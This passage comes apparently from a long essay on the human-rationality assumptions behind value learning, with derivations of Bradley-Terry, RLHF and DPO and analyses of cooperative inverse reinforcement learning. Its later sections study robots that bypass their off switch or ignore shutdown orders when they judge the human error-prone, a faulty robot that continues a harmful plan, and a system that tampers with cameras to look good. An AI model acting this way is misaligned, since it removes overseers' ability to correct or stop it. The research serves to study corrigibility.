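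This is a reasonable defence of transitivity, but it gives up stability, which value learning usually also assumes. In the Boltzmann model with fixed rewards and a positive β, the dish that Ruth picks more than half the time must have the higher reward. Pizza would need a higher reward than soup, soup than curry, and curry than pizza, which is impossible. Data that fit Regenwetter and colleagues' model can therefore contradict the Boltzmann model that most value learning uses.

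Doubts about what people know and see concern the psychology of choice less. A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, would like an AI system to follow a user's current preferences on many matters but defer to the user's future self on hard questions the user can't yet answer. That future self is only a useful guide if the system hasn't manipulated it, so the same researcher treats "make the world good" and "make the user think the world is good" as technically different goals. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a system could achieve the second without the first. The system picks actions that it predicts will look good on camera, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so a person rating the footage would approve of them.

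### Whether the assumptions can be removed later

A researcher might defend all five assumptions as temporary. Whether this is right depends on what kind of idealisation they are. Weisberg distinguishes three kinds. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem to make it solvable and plan to restore the complications later. In minimalist idealisation, they include only the factors that matter most and leave out the rest permanently. In multiple-models idealisation, they build several incompatible models for different purposes and do not expect to merge them.

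The first kind takes its name from Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985). In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) explain it with one of McMullin's examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for it to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity to the model. His version predicted fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's missed, and it reduced to Bohr's version at low speeds. This showed that Bohr's main results did not depend on the false assumption.

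Two of the assumptions about people look Galilean, because a researcher can add a probability that Ruth is tired, or that a camera misleads her, and check that the original result returns as this probability approaches zero. The assumption of near-rational choice is closer to minimalist when researchers treat the pursuit of preferences as the main cause of behaviour and biases as details.

Comparing several models can show which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Wimsatt suggests looking for results that hold across several false models, because such results are less likely to come from any one model's peculiarities. Marketing researchers, for example, often use random-utility models, in which a person's estimate of each option's value varies randomly and they choose whichever seems best at the time. If the variation affects all options alike, these models, like Boltzmann rationality,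 imply that the option chosen more often is the better one. But this agreement is weak evidence, because both models assume that errors do not favour one option, and both would be wrong if tiredness always pushed Ruth towards pizza.

Some philosophers doubt that scientists can remove idealisations, because nobody ever has a full description of the world to return to. Luo and Chua reply that a partial correction is enough, because its purpose is to show where the simple model works. Sommerfeld's atom, for example, still had a proton without internal structure. By this standard, the designers of Ruth's assistant need to know when the simple model can be trusted, perhaps on rested evenings and with familiar dishes, but they don't need a complete theory of Ruth.

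The comparison with physics is weaker on measurement. Physicists had already measured the Rydberg constant, so they could check how close the prediction from Bohr's model was, but nobody can measure how much Ruth values soup. A more detailed model could predict her choices better while getting her values more wrong. For example, it might correctly predict that she orders pizza when tired, but mistakenly assign pizza a higher value for her at those times. A researcher can replace one normative assumption with another, but can't remove them all.

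People may also have nothing like a reward function behind their mistakes. Wimsatt thinks that models which merely leave out a cause are often productive, whereas models of things that do not exist usually offer little to repair. Luo and Chua's example of a failed idealisation is the mechanical structure that physicists once gave to the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light. If people do have something like a reward function, near-rational choice leaves out some causes, but if they don't, adding more biases to the model will not uncover one. Christiano leans towards the second view. He describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and suspects that the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is "reproductive success", which is not what anyone wants an assistant to pursue.

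### Preferences, theory and experiment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preference models distort the target AI systems are meant to aim for. They identify four views that tend to go together: people approximately maximise a utility function, rational agents should do so, an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences, and a system with many users should maximise some aggregate of their preferences. Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these. An assumption adopted as a convenient description of people can thus come to define what a system should do.

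Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks where people are willing to put all their values on one scale. A general assistant should instead meet standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people affected. This would avoid treating Ruth's choices as settling what is in her interests, but anyone who wanted to prove something about a "good assistant" would still have to define one formally. The ARC researcher remarks that people have struggled for years, perhaps millennia, with the lack of a concise set of mathematical rules that captures morality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do suggest some formal replacements, such as utilities with several components or a range of values, which allow two options to be incomparable. They therefore object more to these particular idealisations than to idealising in general.

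A different objection is that developers can skip the theory, build systems and see what happens. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving says that AI companies do hardly any theoretical work on alignment, which he attributes to the success of experiments in machine learning over decades. He argues that experiments on present systems may miss what happens once systems exceed human ability, whereas a mathematical model can describe a system that does not exist yet. He recommends pursuing both approaches and says that the companies may turn out to be right. This is one person's account, and he runs an organisation that is betting on theory.

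Irving's evidence against relying on experiments alone comes partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. His team had trained it to answer factual questions without racism, and it did so fairly well. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer objected that more capable models generalise better. Irving replied that they probably do, but that a current model had recently treated his question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack. These anecdotes show that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new domain, but not how often this happens.

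Theory also has a weak record here. Irving's main example of an obstacle to debate is a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. Theorists had not predicted this problem from their assumptions. Beth Barnes discovered it at OpenAI in experiments with human debaters, and Irving says it is easy to model theoretically now that people know about it. He also says that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting with a superintelligent system, that any of the methods in use for supervising such systems would work.

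Making a theory more realistic often makes it harder to prove anything. Africa and Irving describe this for mathematical models of how AI systems train. The simplest models can be solved exactly on paper, but each ingredient of modern training that a researcher adds, such as reinforcement learning, makes them harder to solve. They would accept a model with about 2,000 interacting quantities that only a computer could solve, which would still be about a billion times smaller than the real system. Models of people involve a similar trade-off. If Ruth's errors are independent, one short formula gives the chance that her most frequent choice is the better one. If her tiredness can last several days, the researcher also has to track how tired she is from one evening to the next. If the assistant's dinners also change her tastes, the researcher has to decide which version of her tastes "better"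 refers to before calculating anything.

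## From an assumption to an algorithm

The assumption about people that AI developers have used most is that people choose near-rationally. Developers derive from it both the scoring functions of RLHF and a newer method that needs no separate scoring function. Both derivations are short enough to give in full, and each uses this assumption at only one step.

### From Luce's axiom to Boltzmann rationality

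In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If Ruth is twice as likely to order pizza as soup when the menu has only those two, she would still be twice as likely to order pizza as soup after curry is added.

This axiom is enough to give every option a score. Let soup have the score v(soup) = 1, and let the score of any other dish be the odds that Ruth picks it over soup, so that v(pizza) = 2. Suppose curry also scores 1. The axiom keeps the odds at 2 : 1 : 1 when all three dishes are on the menu, so she picks pizza half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. In general, as long as no option has zero probability:

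P(c) = v(c) / (sum of v over all the options)

Scores are positive but rewards can be any number, so researchers set v(c) = exp(β r(c)), where r is the reward function, which gives Boltzmann rationality. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) derives the model that roboticists use from Luce's axiom in this way.

The exponential does not restrict Ruth's behaviour any further, because every positive number has a logarithm, and the logarithm of v(pizza) can always be called a reward. The more important claim, that this number measures how good pizza is for Ruth, is a normative assumption that her choices cannot confirm.

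The number β is the inverse of what physicists call temperature. If one of two options is better by 1, a person picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. The formula uses β and r only as a product, so a careful person with mild preferences makes the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) treats β = 1 as the default. If all the data come from one kind of feedback, setting β = 1 only fixes the units of reward. But it can distort the result if a system combines, say, Ruth's orders with her written ratings, and she takes much more care over the ratings.

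*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) reaches the same formula by a different route. Suppose we know only that a person settles for options that are good enough, so that their average reward reaches some level. Many probability distributions satisfy this, and the paper picks the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which commits us to as little else as possible. Adding a multiplier β for the average reward and another, μ, to make the probabilities sum to 1, and then setting the derivative to zero, gives

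−ln p(c) − 1 + β r(c) + μ = 0

so p(c) is proportional to exp(β r(c)). The further the person falls short of the best option, the lower β is. The paper concludes that the model adds no other assumption about how the person chooses. That is a good reason to use it, but only for someone about whom we know nothing else.

Luce's axiom also has the well-known fault of treating near-duplicates as separate options. Bobu and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. When the researchers added two more paths on the right, similar to the first, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did. People seem to have treated the three similar paths almost as one. Only 37 people took part in that version, though the gap from the Boltzmann prediction was statistically significant.

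### Two answers at a time

RLHF mostly avoids near-duplicates by showing raters two answers at a time. With two options, Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), an S-shaped curve that turns any difference d into a probability. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

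Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If 75% of raters prefer answer A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. At 90% it is ln 9, about 2.20, and at 100% it is infinite.

Because differences add up, the model predicts that odds multiply, and data could refute this. If 75% prefer A to B (odds of 3 to 1) and 75% prefer B to C, the odds for A over C should be 9 to 1, or 90%. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) call this Luce's product rule in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, and note that real datasets rarely contain every pair. Ruth's changing moods would violate the rule. She prefers pizza to soup on two thirds of evenings and soup to curry on two thirds, so the rule predicts that she prefers pizza to curry on 80% of evenings, but she does so on only a third. If each answer appears in only one comparison,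 the data cannot test the rule.

The 1.10 could come from one rater who slightly prefers A and sometimes chooses B by mistake. It could equally come from a hundred raters who never make mistakes, 75 of whom firmly want A and 25 of whom firmly want B. In the second case, the number measures the size of the majority, not how much better A is, so a trivial improvement that everyone notices would get a larger difference than an important one that divides people.

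### Fitting the reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this model to train neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the better clip in each pair. One network learned to assign rewards that predicted their choices, and another learned to act to earn those rewards. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach the simulated robot a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a reward function for one by hand.

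Chatbot developers do the same with text. Each comparison consists of a prompt x, the rater's preferred answer w and the rejected answer l. The fitting method follows in three steps.

1. Assume that the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability of this choice is σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)). **This is the line at which the assumption about people enters.**
2. Treat the comparisons as independent, so that the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms.
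3. Choose the reward function that makes the dataset most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

loss = −Σ ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Suppose that 100 raters compare A with B and 75 choose A. If d is A's reward minus B's, the loss is −75 ln σ(d) − 25 ln(1 − σ(d)). It is lowest where σ(d) = 0.75, so d = ln 3, as before. In practice, r is a language model adapted to output one number. It has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it must learn which features of a text raters tend to like.

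Christiano and colleagues knew that the Bradley-Terry model was slightly false. It implies that the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the difference in reward, d, grows, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The probability of choosing A becomes 0.9 σ(d) + 0.05, and a 75% majority now implies a difference of ln 3.5, about 1.25, instead of 1.10. The raters' choices are the same, so the change comes entirely from the assumption. Raters could also say that they couldn't compare two clips. These pairs were left out of the data, but the fitted reward function still ranks the two clips in each pair.

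### Direct preference optimisation

Once developers have a reward model, they train the chatbot to score well on it without moving far from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage. If π(y) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to some prompt, and π₀(y) is the reference model's probability, they maximise

average of r(y) − λ × average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where both averages are over answers drawn from π. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and λ sets the price of moving. (Most papers write β for this price, but it has nothing to do with a rater's rationality.) The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that raters compared. It also discourages the chatbot from giving the same few high-scoring answers every time.

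Developers usually did this with reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation for a single prompt is as follows.

1. Divide the objective by −λ, which turns the maximum into a minimum. The task is now to minimise the average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − r(y)/λ.
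2. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) over all possible answers, and define π₁(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. The quantity to minimise then equals the divergence of π from π₁, minus ln Z. The chatbot's policy does not affect Z, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π₁.
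4. Solve the definition of π₁ for the reward: r(y) = λ ln( π₁(y) / π₀(y) ) + λ ln Z.
5. Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model. Here the assumption about people enters. The model uses only r(w) − r(l), and both rewards contain the same λ ln Z, so that term cancels.

The cancellation makes the method practical, because Z is a sum over every text the chatbot could write and would be far too expensive to compute. What remains is the earlier loss with the reward written in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

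loss = −Σ ln σ( λ ln( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − λ ln( π(l) / π₀(l) ) )

Developers can minimise this directly on the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, λ is 0.5, and 75% of raters prefer A.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 1.099 | 0 |
| π₀ × exp(r/λ) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Best policy π₁, after dividing by Z = 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
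| λ ln(π₁/π₀) | 0.294 | −0.805 |

Each number in the last row is lower than the original reward by λ ln Z, or 0.805. But the numbers still differ from each other by 1.099, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference.

The chatbot now gives answer A 90% of the time, although only 75% of raters preferred it. Lowering the penalty to λ = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, would raise that share to more than 99.99%.

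Steps 1 to 4 do not depend on any claim about how people choose, and would work equally well for a function that scored chess moves. Step 5 does depend on such a claim, but the cancellation requires only that choices depend on differences in reward, not that they follow the exact S-shaped curve. Z would still cancel with the 10% correction for random answers. It would not cancel if raters judged answers against some absolute standard, for instance by choosing carefully between good answers but carelessly between bad ones.

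Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In 58% of comparisons, human judges preferred its summaries of forum posts to those from the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers of openly released models quickly adopted the method in late 2023 and 2024.

### What the derivation guarantees

If raters do follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward function, adding the same bonus to the reward for every answer to a prompt does not affect their choices, so the bonus cannot be inferred from them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a bonus does not change the best policy either. They also prove that any reward function can be written in terms of the chatbot's probabilities, apart from such a bonus, provided that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. So with enough varied comparisons,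 a flexible enough model and exact minimisation, training produces the policy that best balances the raters' reward against the penalty.

With limited data, the guarantee is weaker. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that researchers tacitly assume that the learned reward and the true reward have the same best policy. But they fit the learned reward to comparisons before using it to train a system, and a reward that predicts most comparisons correctly can still be badly wrong about the few answers that this training favours.

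If raters do not follow the model, the algorithm still finds the reward function that best predicts the choices in the data under the Bradley-Terry formula. But the derivation then gives no reason to think that this function measures what is good for anyone.

Ruth's dinners show the difference. She orders pizza seven times out of ten, which implies a reward difference of ln(7/3), about 0.85, in favour of pizza. With λ = 0.5 and a reference model that gives both dishes equal probability, the assistant orders pizza 84% of the time. If Ruth likes pizza better and is a bit careless, her dinners are now worth 2.84 on average, up from 2.70 when she orders for herself. If soup is better for her and she orders pizza because she is tired, they are worth 2.47, down from 2.90. The training data and the final policy are identical in the two cases. Theorems about misspecified choice models address how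 large such losses can become.

Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness as ordinary RLHF. It does not train a separate reward model, but, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes, it still assumes that a reward function represents people's preferences well.

One can try to repair the model by varying β. Researchers usually use a single value for a whole dataset, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting it so that comparisons count for more when they are likely to be more faithful. A low β for the evenings when Ruth is tired would make her choices on those evenings count for little. But somebody still has to supply the normative assumption that tiredness makes her choices less faithful.

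### Premises that the formula hides

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces where these ideas came from. It distinguishes assumptions, which an academic field has stated and defended, from presumptions, which practitioners have simply adopted.

The idea of weighing outcomes by their probability goes back at least to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed, and in 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by a utility function. The optimisation methods used in RLHF came mainly from control theory, where engineers can often define success exactly, for example as using as little energy as possible. RLHF applies those methods to a score fitted to people's opinions of text. Lambert and colleagues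 argue that premises which were reasonable in the original fields can go unexamined in RLHF.

Several of these premises are visible in the notation r(x, y), which gives one number for a prompt and an answer.

**There is one reward function for everybody.** The formula ignores who the rater is. Economists have long disagreed about whether it is possible to compare and add up different people's preferences, but RLHF does so whenever it pools raters. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones. The fitted difference in reward is ln 1.5, about 0.41, and at λ = 0.1 a chatbot that initially gave short and long answers equally often would end up giving short ones 98% of the time. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with people on only about 60 to 75% of comparisons. They ask whether developers should treat disagreement among raters as noise or as information.

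**Context does not matter.** The formula also has no term for the time of day, the layout of the screen or the previous hundred comparisons. Yet layout affects what people prefer, and their preferences may shift as they label more examples. Many raters are also professionals following detailed instructions, so their choices may reflect the instructions, their own values or both. The loss gives questions about health care and questions about food equal weight.

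Reward modeling assumes that raters see everything relevant, but they usually judge little more than the text on the screen, which is what the reward model scores. If an answer contains a false claim that the rater doesn't check, or code that fails a week later, the Bradley-Terry model still treats the rater's approval as evidence of high reward. Lambert and colleagues make the related point that influences outside the problem specification affect people's decisions, even though the reward model has access only to the text.

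They also question whether the reward model contains only the preferences in the collected data. Developers build it from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, and some of the prejudices absorbed from that text may survive the fitting. The usual check, measuring agreement with comparisons held back from training, is unlikely to reveal such problems because those comparisons come from the same raters under the same conditions.

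### How far current training still rests on the model

Fitting a reward model to human comparisons was the central step for the first ChatGPT-style systems, but it no longer is. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised September 2026), Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and they increasingly use *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

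A verifiable reward needs no choice model, because nobody chooses between answers. An answer gets the reward only if it passes a check. This removes Luce's axiom and the assumptions about raters, but it assumes that the check measures what people want. That assumption is plausible for arithmetic and less plausible for software whose tests cover only some of its uses.

The balance between preference data and verifiable rewards has shifted quickly. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, instead emphasised large-scale training on checkable problems, though its last stage also used reward models fitted to preferences to improve its general behaviour. According to Lambert, verifiable rewards are usually used to improve performance where a program can recognise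 success, while preference training shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

Developers have also replaced many human raters with AI systems. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write down principles and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers. Other developers give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. If the judge picks the better of two answers and developers fit a reward model to its picks, the Bradley-Terry mathematics is unchanged, but it now describes an AI system's choices. If the judge scores each answer directly, developers need no choice model. In both cases, they rely on the written principles and on how the judge interprets them.

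Some 2026 recipes make the role of preferences harder to trace because developers train several specialist models and then train one final model to match them, a process called distillation. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. The final model could inherit the effects of a reward model used on one of its teachers, even if the last stage involved no comparisons. The companies behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude have not published full details of their training, so outsiders can't say exactly how much of those systems' behaviour still depends on the Bradley-Terry model.

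## Finding out what fails when the assumption is false

The derivations behind RLHF show what an algorithm achieves if its assumption about people is true. A stress test runs the same algorithm in cases where the assumption is false to see what happens.

1. Fix the assumption and the algorithm that follows from it.
2. Invent a person who departs slightly from the assumption, and choose that person's reward function.
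3. Run the unchanged algorithm on the invented person's behaviour.
4. Calculate the regret, then repeat with a larger departure.

Because the researcher has chosen the reward function, finding the regret is a matter of arithmetic.

A rule that counts Ruth's choices and orders the dish she picks more often assumes that her errors are independent and that she usually picks the better dish. Suppose soup is worth 5 to her and pizza 2, and she picks soup when she is rested and pizza when she is tired. If tired evenings come in runs, her errors are not independent, but if she is tired on only 40% of evenings, the count still favours soup in the long run and the regret is zero. If she is tired on 60% of them, the assistant orders pizza and she loses 3 every evening. The regret jumps from 0 to 3 when the share of tired evenings passes 50%.

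### A game in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes value learning as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself.

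The game rests on strong assumptions: there is a true θ, it never changes, and the person knows it. Both players also start from the same probabilities, and the optimal pair of strategies is the one they would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the person learned θ.

In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot assumes that she acts as she would alone. If she makes two paperclips, it concludes that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and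 makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own items but gains her 3.2 on the robot's.

People therefore have a good reason to violate the assumption that they act as if nobody were learning from them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect this. The violation helps because the person knows how the robot will interpret her, but an accidental violation can make the robot's output worth much less. If θ is 0.9 and she makes one of each only because she is short of wire, the robot again makes 50 of each, worth 50, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

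### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a smaller game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Ruth's assistant would be taking the third option if it showed her each order before paying.

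The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to U = +10 and 0.2 to U = −20.

- If it acts at once, the average value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- If it defers to a faultless person, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.
- If it defers to a person who decides wrongly with probability e, the average is 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e.

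Deferring is better than acting if 8 − 12e is more than 4, which means e must be below one third. If the person decides by tossing a coin, e is one half and deferring is worth only 2, so a robot that maximises value for her will bypass the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For people who make mistakes, they assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

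σ² × (how quickly approval becomes more likely as U rises, on average) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

Uncertainty therefore favours deference only if the person's decisions depend on U in the right direction. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason, so the car should not offer one.

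A more confident robot defers only to a person who makes fewer mistakes. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 9.5 − 10.5e, so deferring is better only if e is below about 0.095. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain, and knows the person to be irrational, has less reason to defer, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the person communicates a preference and the robot estimates her utilities from it. It proves that if the person is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not enough by itself, since the robot facing a coin-tosser is uncertain and still bypasses her.

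So far the robot has known e. To stress-test the robot's assumption, we can fix its estimate of e and vary the true value. A robot that assumes e = 0 always defers, and one that assumes e = 0.4 always acts.

| True e | Value if the robot defers | Regret if it assumes e = 0 | Regret if it assumes e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Assuming that people are faultless is false in all three rows but costs something only in the last.

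A single error rate also combines two kinds of mistake that do different amounts of harm. If the person blocks good actions with probability b and allows bad ones with probability a, deferring is worth 8 − 8b − 4a, which is more than the 4 from acting at once if 2b + a is less than 1. If she approves everything (a = 1, b = 0), deferring is worth the same as acting at once. If she blocks 60% of good actions, deferring is worse than acting at once even if she catches every bad one.

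### An error inside the robot's idea of reward

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty about the action is accurate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the programmers made a mistake. In its game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe plan is worth 1, and a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ and recommends actions. In 10% of cases, the robot's code contains a sign error, so it calculates the value of the risky plan as 2 + 52θ.

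Suppose θ is 1 and the code is faulty, which happens 5% of the time. The robot expects 54 from a plan that will lose 50, and no recommendation changes its choice. Evidence that θ is 1 only raises its estimate of the harmful plan's value. Even with the best advice, the average value of the game is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, so the person would be better off not using the robot.

Adding a shutdown instruction partway through the risky plan doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects 54 from continuing, so it continues. Carey then tries several repairs.

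- The programmers hard-code obedience to the instruction. The person can now recommend the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a way around the point at which the instruction works, the faulty robot takes it.
- They give the robot a large reward for shutting down. Then the correctly programmed robot shuts down too, and nobody gets any value from it.
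- They set the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, and fails if avoiding it gains the robot a little, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot interprets θ correctly and has correct beliefs about it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that programmers can verify, not on the rest of the system being free of errors.

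His numbers make the problem look as bad as possible. If the risky plan lost 10 instead of 50, the same sign error would leave the game worth 0.95 on average, even without a shutdown instruction. But people want an off switch mainly for rare and very harmful errors. His example shows that the robot's uncertainty about θ does not protect against an error in the formula that uses θ.

### Many rounds and costly questions

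The off-switch game lasts one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up no future reward. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the person, who never makes mistakes, tells it to shut down. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds in which the second might be good. If the second action has a 0.8 chance of being worth 10 a round, staying on and asking the person about it is worth 99 × 8 = 792 on average, compared with 0 for shutting down. The robot therefore disobeys, even though it shares the person's goal.

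The post also repairs the game by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". A person who thinks another action might be good can now say "wait", so a person who says "shut down" must mean that no remaining action is worth taking. In the original game, the robot misread "shut down" because the person had too few ways to express herself.

Two further changes are harder to repair. Over many rounds, the person has to judge long conditional plans, and people judge those less reliably than single actions. If the robot knows that she orders shutdowns by mistake 10% of the time, it may sometimes do better by ignoring her. Asking about one small step at a time would reduce her errors, but each question takes time, and a household robot that asked permission to touch every plate would be safe but nearly useless. In the worked example with e = 0.1, deferring is worth 6.8,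 so the robot should ask only if the time the question takes is worth less than 2.8.

A commenter on the post argues that the main problem is a false model of human irrationality, not the irrationality itself. A robot that knows exactly how a person errs can still learn from her decisions. This seems right about learning, since even someone who always gave the wrong answer would be perfectly informative to a robot that knew it. But the threshold of one third holds even for a robot with a perfectly accurate e, so a correct model of her errors doesn't guarantee that the robot will obey her. The same commenter doubts that small steps are always easy to judge, since nobody can tell whether a single bit sent over the internet is harmful.

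### People who do not yet know what they want

All these games assume that the person knows the reward function. Armstrong shows what can go wrong with a short imagined dialogue. An AI system asks a person what they really want, and they answer "money". It asks whether they are sure, and they say yes. If the system assumes that people know their own reward function, it has no reason to doubt this answer, so it starts maximising money.

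Suppose instead that the system assumes people have only partial models of what they want, which work in familiar situations. It would then treat "money" as a rough summary and test it, perhaps by asking how the person would feel if they had a great deal of money but could buy nothing with it and everyone despised them. The system may still fail to work out what the person wants, but it keeps asking. Armstrong accepts that the stronger assumption is harmless in many settings and expects disaster only if designers push it to the extreme.

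The assumption causes harm by making further questions look worthless. Suppose asking a question loses 1 unit of utility but would prevent a mistake that loses 1,000. A system that assigns the mistake a probability of 1% will ask, because asking avoids an expected loss of 10 units. If the assumption makes the system assign a probability of zero, it will never ask, so it won't find out that it was wrong.

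In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong considers a system that can predict people's answers without asking. It predicts that a person offered heroin would normally refuse, but would normally want more after being given some, and that rewording the question can reverse either answer. If the system has to assume that people know their own reward function, it needs a strange function to fit these answers. One candidate makes heroin bad for a person if the system asks first, and very good if the system forces them to take it before asking. If the system gives that candidate enough weight, it will calculate that the best action is to force heroin on people.

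Refusing to change anyone's preferences would be too strict a fix. Armstrong imagines someone who dislikes strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries, and gently persuading that person to try them seems fine. Telling the two cases apart requires a normative assumption about which changes of preference are legitimate. Rohin Shah, whose defence of these cooperative games prompted the post, agreed that the games do not come close to supplying one. He claimed only that a system following the best strategy for such a game will not manipulate its own learning, as judged by the probabilities it started with.

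### Which errors the inference tolerates

Single examples can't show how common such failures are. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) characterise exactly which errors some standard methods tolerate. The learner assumes one planner while the person uses another, and the learner finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy if its assumption were true. Skalse and Abate ask whether this function has the same best policies as the true one, or, by a stronger standard, whether it ranks all policies the same way.

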